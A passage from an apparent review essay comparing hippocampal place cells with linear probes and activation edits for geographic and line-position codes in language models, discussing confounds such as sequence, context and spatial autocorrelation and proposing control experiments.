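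Stimulating the start-zone cells made the mice overshoot the reward zone more often than stimulating the reward-zone cells did. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the stimulation sometimes set back the mouse's estimate of how far it had come, and that what it saw along the track only partly corrected the error. The start zone was centred about 35 centimetres along the track. A mouse whose estimate was set all the way back to that point would expect the reward zone after another 125 centimetres, at the 230-centimetre mark, beyond the end of the track.

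The experiment is direct evidence that place cells influence behaviour, and that the influence depends on where their fields are. It does not show that the cells represent location. Every run began at the same end and the reward was always in the same zone, so a cell with a field at 165 centimetres could represent that location, the distance run or the approach of a reward. Any of these could explain the early licking, and the overshooting fits distance run at least as well as location.

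Robinson and colleagues estimate that they activated only one or two of the rare cells that fire near a reward wherever it is, but they could not rule out that these cells contributed. Moving the reward would be a stronger test. If cells whose fields stayed at the old reward zone represent location, activating them should no longer cause licking once the mice have learned the new zone.

The stimulation also suppressed some untargeted place cells, and by the end of a session place fields had shifted towards the middle of the track. In later trials with reward-zone stimulation, the mice began to slow down before they reached the stimulation point. They had evidently learned something about that point, so their behaviour did not depend only on the map they had at the start.

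### A map-based task and a body-centred one

Silencing cells tests whether an animal needs them. In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026) trained rats to find food in one of six sand-filled wells in a square arena. The correct well changed from day to day, and the rats had to remember it for 90 minutes.

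In the map-based ("allocentric") version, rats started from different sides of the arena, so no single sequence of turns led to the food. In the body-centred ("egocentric") version, they started from the same side throughout a session and could repeat the same route. Hiding the surrounding room with curtains confirmed that the rats used different strategies in the two versions. Their performance fell to chance in the map-based version but was as good as before in the body-centred one.

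Rats had place cells in both versions of the task, but the cells' firing depended on the strategy. A larger share of cells were place cells in the map-based task, and cells in the body-centred task tended to have more fields. The strategy also affected firing in the ten seconds before a trial, while the rat waited in a box at the edge of the arena. Some of the cells active in the box had fields at distant wells. Most of these cells represented a single well in the map-based task, but they often represented two or more in the body-centred task.

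Gobbo and colleagues then used light in a new group of rats to suppress firing in dorsal CA1, the part of the hippocampus where they had recorded. Silencing it while the rats waited in the box made those in the map-based task choose wrong wells more often, but had no effect in the body-centred task. The light had no effect on rats without the light-sensitive protein needed for silencing. Silencing dorsal CA1 for the whole trial did not cause significantly more impairment than silencing it only during the wait.

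Rats in both tasks had to remember the day's well, so a general loss of memory does not explain the difference. The rats in the body-centred task probably had place cells, like the recorded rats, but they could perform the task without activity in this region. An experimenter could therefore have decoded location from place-cell activity that the task did not require.

The light suppressed most cells in the region, whatever they represented, so the experiment doesn't show that place fields guide the choice. Nor does it show that the map contains distances and directions. Rats in the map-based task could find the day's well from a starting box they had not used while learning its location that day, but they were already familiar with the arena, so a network of known routes, as in the clone-structured graph, might have been enough.

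### Space neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark searched language models for individual neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their coordinate probes. They found "space neurons", whose activity varied with the location of the place named in the text, whether a city or a natural landmark. The probe guided the search, but the model had learned these neurons in ordinary training on text. Gurnee and Tegmark regard them as very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features.

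The later version of their paper describes interventions in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. In the most specific one, the researchers held the activity of one "time neuron" at different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing this neuron alone could change the decade the model predicted.

They set each of two space neurons to zero, rather than trying to move a place in this way. They then ran the model on Wikipedia articles and listed the ten contexts in which its predictions worsened most. For one neuron, all ten were about climate, and in seven the correct token was a code from the Köppen climate classification. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, which, assuming the usual natural logarithms, means that the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its original value. For the other neuron, the correct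 word was "Europe" in five contexts and "Western" or "Southern" in two.

Both neurons therefore affect the model's predictions, but a neuron that represented only "tropical" or "European" could have produced these lists. Such a neuron's activity would also vary with location, because climate varies with latitude and continents differ in longitude.

### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the coordinates themselves. They used DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities. They then changed a city's activation h in small steps:

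h(new) = h − ∂L/∂h

L is the probe's error relative to a chosen location, and its derivative points in the direction that increases this error fastest. Subtracting the derivative moves the probe's estimate towards the chosen location, and adding it moves the estimate away. The weights of the probe and the language model don't change.

In one experiment, a separate classifier predicted each city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Edits towards the city's true location raised the classifier's accuracy, edits away from it lowered accuracy, and random changes had no effect. In another, GPT-Neo had to name the country itself by completing a sentence about where the city "is located". The table shows the effect of 80 steps at layer 12. The last column gives the change in the correct country's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

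| Direction of the edit | Accuracy | Correct country in top five | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | +0.002 | +0.004 | +0.01 |
| Away from the true location | −0.50 | −0.70 | −9.25 |

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) presents this as an example of a test that could show that the map is used, because the edits strengthen or weaken the match between the activations and the real world. But the effects in the two rows are very unequal. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already performing close to its best. That is hard to accept, because its accuracy fell by 0.50 to nearly zero, so before the edit it had been naming the wrong country for about half of the cities. Correcting the coordinates fixed almost none of these errors.

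The edits away from the true location may also have been much larger than the edits towards it. With a linear probe and squared error, each step is proportional to the current error. If the probe starts 5 degrees off and each step changes the error by 10%, 80 steps towards the true location reduce the error to about 0.001 degrees, while 80 steps away increase it to more than 10,000 degrees. Activations that far from anything in training could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to geography. Chen and colleagues also used other probes and another error measure, for which the imbalance could be smaller.

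Their most specific edit moved Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. In the classifier, the logits for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country. This pattern could come from a model with a map or from one with only a list of countries.

Suppose a model has only Gurnee and Tegmark's hypothetical code, with one feature per country, and knows five countries. A probe for longitude weights each feature by the country's longitude, so an edit along the probe's direction changes every feature in proportion to that weight. The table shows what happens to Tokyo when the edit continues until the probe gives 58 degrees west, the longitude of Buenos Aires:

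| Country | Longitude (east positive) | Feature before | Feature after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 138 | 1 | 0.49 |
| South Korea | 128 | 0 | −0.47 |
| China | 104 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Brazil | −52 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Argentina | −64 | 0 | 0.24 |

The South American features rise, the Asian ones fall and Japan remains the highest, as in the real experiment. GPT-Neo may not work this way, but the result can't rule it out, because Chen and colleagues measured only countries, and a shift in country associations changes those directly.

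### Position in a line of text

The best-tested place-like code in a language model represents position in a line of text rather than geographic location. Some documents, such as old emails, have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line breaks, a model has to count the characters already in the line, infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. None of these numbers appears in the input, because tokens do not come with their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

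Gurnee and colleagues began with features, which are recurring patterns of activation that an algorithm extracts without any labels. Ten features followed the character count, each over a limited range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. They compare these features to place cells on a one-dimensional track. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports features with similar hill-shaped profiles in openly available models.

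Cells that follow distance on a treadmill are a closer match for features that track position in a line. A character's position in a line is by definition the number of characters since the last line break, so no experiment could separate location from sequence. Some features also depend on context. Of three that are active between about 20 and 45 characters into a line, one responds at every line width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

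The average activations for the different character counts lie on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which would suggest that the model stores it as a single quantity along one direction. The researchers had started with linear probes and made little progress, partly because they did not yet know which quantities to look for. For example, they had not known to distinguish the character count from the line width.

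The curve makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. In a simplified version, both are angles on a circle, a for the count and b for the width. The dot product of the two points is:

cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b)

The dot product of the vectors for character count and line width is highest when the count equals the width. If the model stored each as a single number, their product would keep growing as the line filled up. If the model first rotates the count vector by a fixed angle, the peak comes a fixed number of characters before the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found several attention heads that perform such rotations, each with a different offset.

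They then tested whether the model depends on this code by zeroing the dimensions that hold the count. This greatly worsened predictions only where a line break came next. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random dimensions.

A more precise test set the count to a chosen value. In the test prompt, the line width was 50 characters, the current line already had 42, and the next word, "aluminum." with the space before it, needed ten more. That would exceed the width, so the model predicted a line break. The researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count, such as 30, at which the word would fit. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

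The averages may also reflect other quantities that vary with the count, such as the number of words so far. But the edit predictably changed a decision that depends on length, and the researchers could trace the steps between the edit and the decision.

They also used the mechanism to predict an error. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in lists of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the test prompt drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect, and those that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more. Because this test changes the text instead of the activations, an unnatural internal state cannot explain the result.

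### Separating coordinates from countries

Researchers often compare an edit with a random edit of the same size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses this control for edits meant to switch the language of a model's output. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) added noise to the directions that represented dates and durations. This impaired reasoning about time, while the same amount of noise in random directions had almost no effect. Such controls rule out general disruption, but they can't distinguish coordinates from country associations, because an edit to either would have more effect than a random edit.

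*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds a check for side effects. After an edit meant to turn one concept into another, the researchers tested the model on a third concept that should have stayed the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, their best method scored 0.56 for producing the intended change, but it made 21% of previously correct answers about the third concept wrong. An edit to a city's location needs a similar check on the city's country, language and climate.

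Newer research has not settled whether models use the geographic coordinates that probes decode. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) includes geography prompts, but the answers are countries, continents and languages, and the edits come from differences between those answers. *World Modeling in Transformers* says that it does not show the Manhattan model using the coordinates that a probe accurately decodes. Its evidence that the model uses spatial information comes from a separate signal, which the paper calls a goal compass.

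A better control would move a city in steps, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count. If the model uses coordinates, Italy should become the top answer when the edited city reaches Italy's latitude and longitude. If the model instead stores a list of independent countries, an edit along the longitude direction would barely change Italy's feature, because Italy is only about 12 degrees east. The features of countries at extreme longitudes would change much more, so Italy would never become the top answer.

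A model with only a richer set of regional features might still pass that test, so a stricter test would move a city within its own country. A researcher could take the probe's direction for latitude, remove the part that country, region and language labels can predict, and use the remainder to shift the model's representation of Lyon as far north as Lille. Barenholtz's results suggest that enough of the direction would remain, since Llama-2's activations still ordered places within countries after country labels were removed. If the model uses coordinates, it should now answer that Lyon is north of Paris but still in France, whereas if it relies on country associations, it should still answer that Lyon is south of Paris and in France.

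A negative result would be harder to interpret. The model might answer from a memorised sentence about Lyon, or the edit might have produced an activation unlike any the model normally computes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that interventions commonly produce such activations. For example, if normal activations lie on a circle of radius 1, combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is not on the circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), edits that followed the curve of the model's activations for concepts such as days of the week led to natural patterns of answers, while straight-line edits did not.

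A researcher could replace Lyon's activation with the average activation for towns around Lille, which would keep the edit close to natural activations, as the line-break study did with character counts. But that average would also bring in the vocabulary of northern France, so this edit, though the most natural, is the most open to the objection about associations. A convincing experiment would need to make both kinds of edit and show that each changes the answer about Paris.

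## Where the comparison between hippocampus and language model fails

A confound is something that varies with the quantity a researcher wants to measure and could explain the result instead. Most confounds in place-cell research have a counterpart in probing, but some take such a different form in probing that researchers need a different test.

| Confound | Form in animals | Form in language models | Test available for language models |
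|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The animal reaches a spot after the same steps, time or distance on every run | Names of nearby places occur near the same words in the training text | Run the probe on static word embeddings, or change the training text |
| Context | Firing at one spot changes with the task, route or direction | The activation for one name changes with the rest of the prompt | Put the name in different prompts about the same place |
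| Properties tied to a location | A sound, smell or reward occurs in only one part of the enclosure | Nearby places share a country, language and climate | Check the order of places within countries |
| Similarity between neighbours | A drifting cell fires at similar rates on successive trials | Nearby towns have similar activations | Leave whole regions out of the probe's training |
| Clues in the input | The view changes gradually as the animal moves | The spelling of a name hints at the location | Train a probe on spelling alone, or on an untrained model |
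| A powerful decoder | The decoder combines many cells and learns from true positions | The probe combines thousands of numbers and learns from true coordinates | Give the probes being compared equally many numbers |
| Unused information | The animal can do the task without the cells that carry location | Later layers do not depend on what the probe decodes | Edit the activations and check the output |

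Clues in the input, powerful decoders and unused information cause similar problems in both fields. For example, a probe's R² tends to rise with the number of inputs it can combine. In *World Properties without World Models*, the language models supplied thousands of numbers per name and the static embeddings only 300, so Barenholtz also compared them after reducing each to 300. The other confounds differ more between the fields.

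### A rat's position and a city's coordinates

A place cell's firing varies with the animal's current location, whereas a probe for cities estimates the fixed location of a city named in the text. The correct coordinates for Paris are the same in every prompt about Paris, and they do not describe the model's own location.

An experimenter can vary less about a city than about a rat's visit to a location. A rat can reach the same spot by another route or for another purpose, but Paris always has the same country, language and climate. A closer animal counterpart to a city name would be activity that represents a place where the animal is not. Gobbo and colleagues recorded something like this in rats waiting in a box, when some of the active cells had place fields at distant wells. Unlike a language model, though, those rats had visited the wells and were about to go to one.

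*Cholinergic modulation of spatial learning, memory and navigation* (2018) reports that people with hippocampal damage keep spatial memories they acquired long before the damage. Long-held knowledge of places may therefore not depend on the hippocampus at all in people. Knowing where Paris is may be more like such a memory than like a rat's sense of its current position. If so, place cells are a poor standard for judging a geographic code, and a language model could have a map of the world without any units that resemble place cells.

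### From the recording to the training text

On the constant-speed track, location, time and distance increase together during the recording, so the experimenter can separate them by changing the speed. A prompt that contains only a place name describes no journey, so there is no speed to change. The name is usually a short sequence, since Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world data into more than one token, with a median of three. The model has to combine these tokens to identify the place, but they don't describe a route to it.

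For city names, the sequence confound lies in the training text. The order of words there shaped the model's activations before the researcher wrote a prompt, so changing the prompt can't undo it. A researcher has to change the text or compare the model with a simpler one trained on similar text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* takes the first approach by deleting month pairs, and Barenholtz takes the second by using static embeddings.

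Effects of context also have to be interpreted differently in a language model. A hippocampal cell that fires differently at the same spot when the task changes does not respond to location alone. But if the activation for "Paris" changes when the sentence is about Texas, it may have become more accurate, because the name now refers to another town. Similarly, "May" is both a month and an ordinary verb, and when a prompt makes clear that it is a month, the months' activations form a more regular circle from layer to layer. A fair test of context therefore has to change the prompt without changing which place the name refers to.

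Transformers trained on walks are a closer match for the rat than language models prompted with city names, because their prompts contain a path. Researchers can separate position from route in these models by deleting the record of moves, but they can't do this with a list of city names because it contains no moves.

### Successive trials and neighbouring towns

Spikes form a time series, so a neuron whose firing drifts slowly can seem to follow a slowly changing quantity. A language model's activations don't drift this way from one place name to the next, because each name is a separate input. A researcher can run Lyon through the model before or after Tokyo without changing either activation.

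Towns do have neighbours on the ground, however, and geographers have a name for the tendency of nearby places to have similar values: spatial autocorrelation. They often measure it with Moran's I:

I = (N/W) × Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the value at place i, x̄ is the average over all N places, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if places i and j count as neighbours and 0 otherwise. The upper sum includes every pair of places in both directions, and W is the sum of the weights. With many places, I is close to 0 if values are scattered at random, positive if neighbours are alike and negative if they differ.

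Suppose four villages lie along a road and a unit's activations for them are 4, 4, 0 and 0. The average is 2, so the differences from it are 2, 2, −2 and −2. Multiplying the differences within each of the three neighbouring pairs gives 4, −4 and 4, which add up to 8 when each pair counts twice. Moran's I is then (4/6) × (8/16), or 0.33.

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero applied this measure to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025). They reasoned that if the model encodes places without regard to space, activations for neighbouring places should not be correlated. They used 20,343 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four states in the north-eastern United States. Many names are ambiguous (there is a Verona in both Italy and New Jersey), so each prompt also gave the UK country, Italian province or US state.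 They averaged each unit's activations over the prompt's tokens at three layers.

Of the 12,288 units, 1,841 (15%) had a significant Moran's I of at least 0.3, but the region names in the prompts could account for much of this. In the village example, if the first two villages were in one country and the last two in another, the unit could be responding only to the country's name. With 50 villages in each country instead of two, Moran's I would be 0.98. Moran's I is therefore no better than R² at distinguishing a map from a list of countries.

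One unit had very high values for the state of New York and for Northern Ireland, both named in the prompts. Its values also rose from northern to southern Italy, although the Italian prompts named only provinces. De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that the model may encode broader regions or locations as part of the names. The Italian gradient is better evidence of this than the high values for New York, but it could also come from vocabulary that changes gradually from north to south.

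Neuroscientists can correct for drift without losing anything they wanted to measure, because drift has nothing to do with the task. But removing all spatial autocorrelation would remove the map too, because similarity between neighbours is part of what makes a code map-like. Researchers should instead avoid treating neighbouring towns as independent evidence. If the training set contains ten towns around Lyon, a good prediction for Lyon shows little more than that Lyon's activation resembles theirs.

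Shuffling the coordinates among the places is too easy a test, because the shuffled coordinates no longer vary smoothly from town to town. A closer match to the pseudo-sessions of Meshulam and colleagues would be a set of maps of invented quantities that vary as smoothly as latitude but in different patterns. If a probe predicted these quantities as well as it predicts latitude, its score for latitude would show that nearby places have similar activations, but not that the activations track latitude more closely than any other smooth pattern.

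### One cell or thousands of units

Neuroscientists have usually started from single cells, while a probe reads a direction across thousands of units. But both fields have used both approaches. *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* recounts how Matt Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded enough place cells at once to reconstruct a rat's location, and Gurnee and Tegmark found individual "space neurons" in language models.

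A probe is fitted to known positions, so it can assemble a latitude direction from units that each respond to a single country. A place cell's firing is recorded rather than fitted, although the experimenter may have picked the best example out of hundreds.

Researchers turned to directions partly because single units seemed unreadable. De Sabbata and colleagues found that the same unit often had high values for several unrelated areas, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are meant to be active at once. Of its 32,768 features, 99.53% stayed at zero for every place name. Of the 150 or so that were ever active, 67 (more than 40%) met their standard for spatial autocorrelation. De Sabbata and colleagues counted those 67 as a share of all the features (0.2%) and took this as a sign that geographic information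 is sparse and diffuse. One of the 67 covered southern Italy, and another covered both north-eastern Italy and north-western England.

Findings from late 2026 suggest that single neurons are more readable than researchers had thought. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job.

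In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent concepts related to the fact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) reports that larger models need more active neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. So even if each neuron is readable, a model's knowledge of Lyon may be spread over a great many of them.

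These results do not contradict those of De Sabbata and colleagues, who studied the values that follow the attention step. The newer studies examined neurons in the step after attention.

Readable neurons make language models more like the hippocampus, but they also bring back the problem with place fields. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) describes a "Colorado" neuron. If such a neuron responds to the names of towns in Colorado, its activity plotted on a map would show a compact field, even if it represents only that a town belongs to the state. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the token "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron that added "Paris" for both the French capital and the town in Texas would be just as readable, but its activity would depend on the word rather than the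 location.

### What researchers can repeat and change

A researcher can run "Lyon" through a language model, edit the activation, then run the unedited model again and get the same result as before. A rat never makes exactly the same run twice, and an experiment can change the animal, as it did in the study by Robinson and colleagues. Researchers can also measure every unit in the model, whereas recordings from an animal cover only some of its cells.

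A thousand identical runs of a language model are still only one observation, so independent evidence has to come from different names and prompts.

Language models also allow comparisons that are impossible in animals. A researcher can create an untrained copy of a model with the same design, but cannot obtain a rat with an untrained hippocampus. Some developers also publish their models' training text, although Meta has not done so for Llama-2. A researcher who controlled the training text could run the kind of test that Barenholtz recommends, in which location and vocabulary conflict. The text could describe distances and train journeys that place invented towns near Lyon, but mention those towns alongside Japanese surnames and dishes. If a probe trained on real cities placed the towns in Japan, it would be following vocabulary, whereas vocabulary would be a poor explanation if it placed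 them near Lyon.

Training a large model from scratch for this test would be expensive, but training a small model, or further training an existing one, would cost far less. Other controls, such as static embeddings and spelling, require no new language model. Leaving these confounds untested is therefore harder to justify in a probe study than in a study that would need new animals and months of recording.

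### What researchers knew before they found the correlation

Studies of brain damage, as well as place cells, provide evidence that the hippocampus has a spatial role. In the Morris water maze, a rat has to find a platform hidden under the surface of a pool. *A critical review of the allocentric spatial representation and its neural underpinnings* (2014) describes a classic experiment in which rats with hippocampal lesions could not use distant cues to find the platform. They found it normally when a brightly coloured cue was placed above it, so they could still swim and wanted to escape. *From A to Z* (2012), a review of research on grid cells, reports that people with damage to the hippocampus and surrounding cortex have difficulty navigating, remembering the relative locations of objects and visualising imagined scenes.

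The lesion evidence is also confounded. *Cholinergic modulation of spatial learning, memory and navigation* recounts an experiment in which Clark and colleagues marked the platform with one of four identical beacons, so that rats had to use distant cues to choose the right one. If lesions removed only the map, the rats should have forgotten which beacon was correct but still searched near the beacons. They did not search near the beacons, which suggests a broader loss of memory. Grid cells further support a spatial role, although their regular pattern can also arise from learning sequences.

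Earlier evidence suggested that geography in language models reflects word associations. Barenholtz cites a 2009 study in which Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities with latent semantic analysis, a method based on which words occur together. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that three early transformers predicted city coordinates no better than static Word2Vec embeddings. Gurnee and Tegmark object that this study used small models and few cities, and their own probes on Llama-2 score much higher than static embeddings do.

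What a researcher should conclude from a new correlation depends on earlier evidence. Suppose a result is three times as likely if a system has a map than if it doesn't. A researcher who started with even odds that the system has a map should move to 3 to 1, while one who started at 1 to 9 should reach only 1 to 3. A neuroscientist who knows about the lesions can therefore reasonably draw a stronger conclusion from a place field than an AI researcher can from an equally convincing probe. However, the lesions don't help determine what drives a particular cell, so treadmill experiments are still needed.

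### A transformer that resembles a hippocampal model

The two systems may also be more alike than these differences suggest. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) compares a modified transformer with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a computer model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring cortex. Both learn to predict what an agent will observe next as it moves through a grid. For example, suppose an agent sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig and then west. The models should predict the cat, even if the agent has never gone west from the pig before.

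The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine keeps a location code g, which it updates after every move, and stores each observation x together with the code for its location. To predict an observation, it compares the current code with the stored ones:

x(predicted) ∝ Σ (g(now) · g(then)) x(then)

The sum runs over all earlier moments. If the four corners of the walk have perpendicular codes of length 1, the current code has a dot product of 1 with the code stored for the cat and 0 with the others, so the sum returns the cat. Attention in the modified transformer has nearly the same form:

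x(predicted) = Σ softmax(e(now) · e(then)) x(then)

Softmax converts the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. The location code becomes e, the transformer's position encoding. In an ordinary transformer, a position encoding marks where a token comes in the text. Whittington and colleagues instead made it depend on the agent's moves, using rules the network learned in training. They also made attention compare only position encodings and retrieve only observations.

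After the model was trained on walks through many grids, its position encodings had patterns like those of grid cells. Whittington and colleagues then treated each stored moment as a "memory neuron", which is active when the current position encoding resembles the stored one. The memory neurons had compact fields like those of place cells, and their fields moved unpredictably between environments. Location drives the fields in this model through a match with a remembered moment, not through stored coordinates.

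The equations match only under simplifying assumptions. The derivation uses a single step of memory retrieval, leaves out a nonlinear function and assumes that some extra weights become constant during learning. Whittington and colleagues claim only that transformers are related to models of the hippocampus. They do not take the similar patterns that transformers and the brain develop as evidence that the two are closely related.

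The result is a good reason to apply lessons from place cells to transformers that learn from walks, especially if their position encodings depend on moves. It gives much less support to comparing place cells with a probe for cities, because an ordinary language model's position encoding tracks where the word "Paris" comes in a sentence rather than the city's location. Whittington and colleagues suggest that in language, the structure corresponding to space would be grammar. They also note that people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, so if any part of the brain processes language as a transformer does, it is probably in the cortex.
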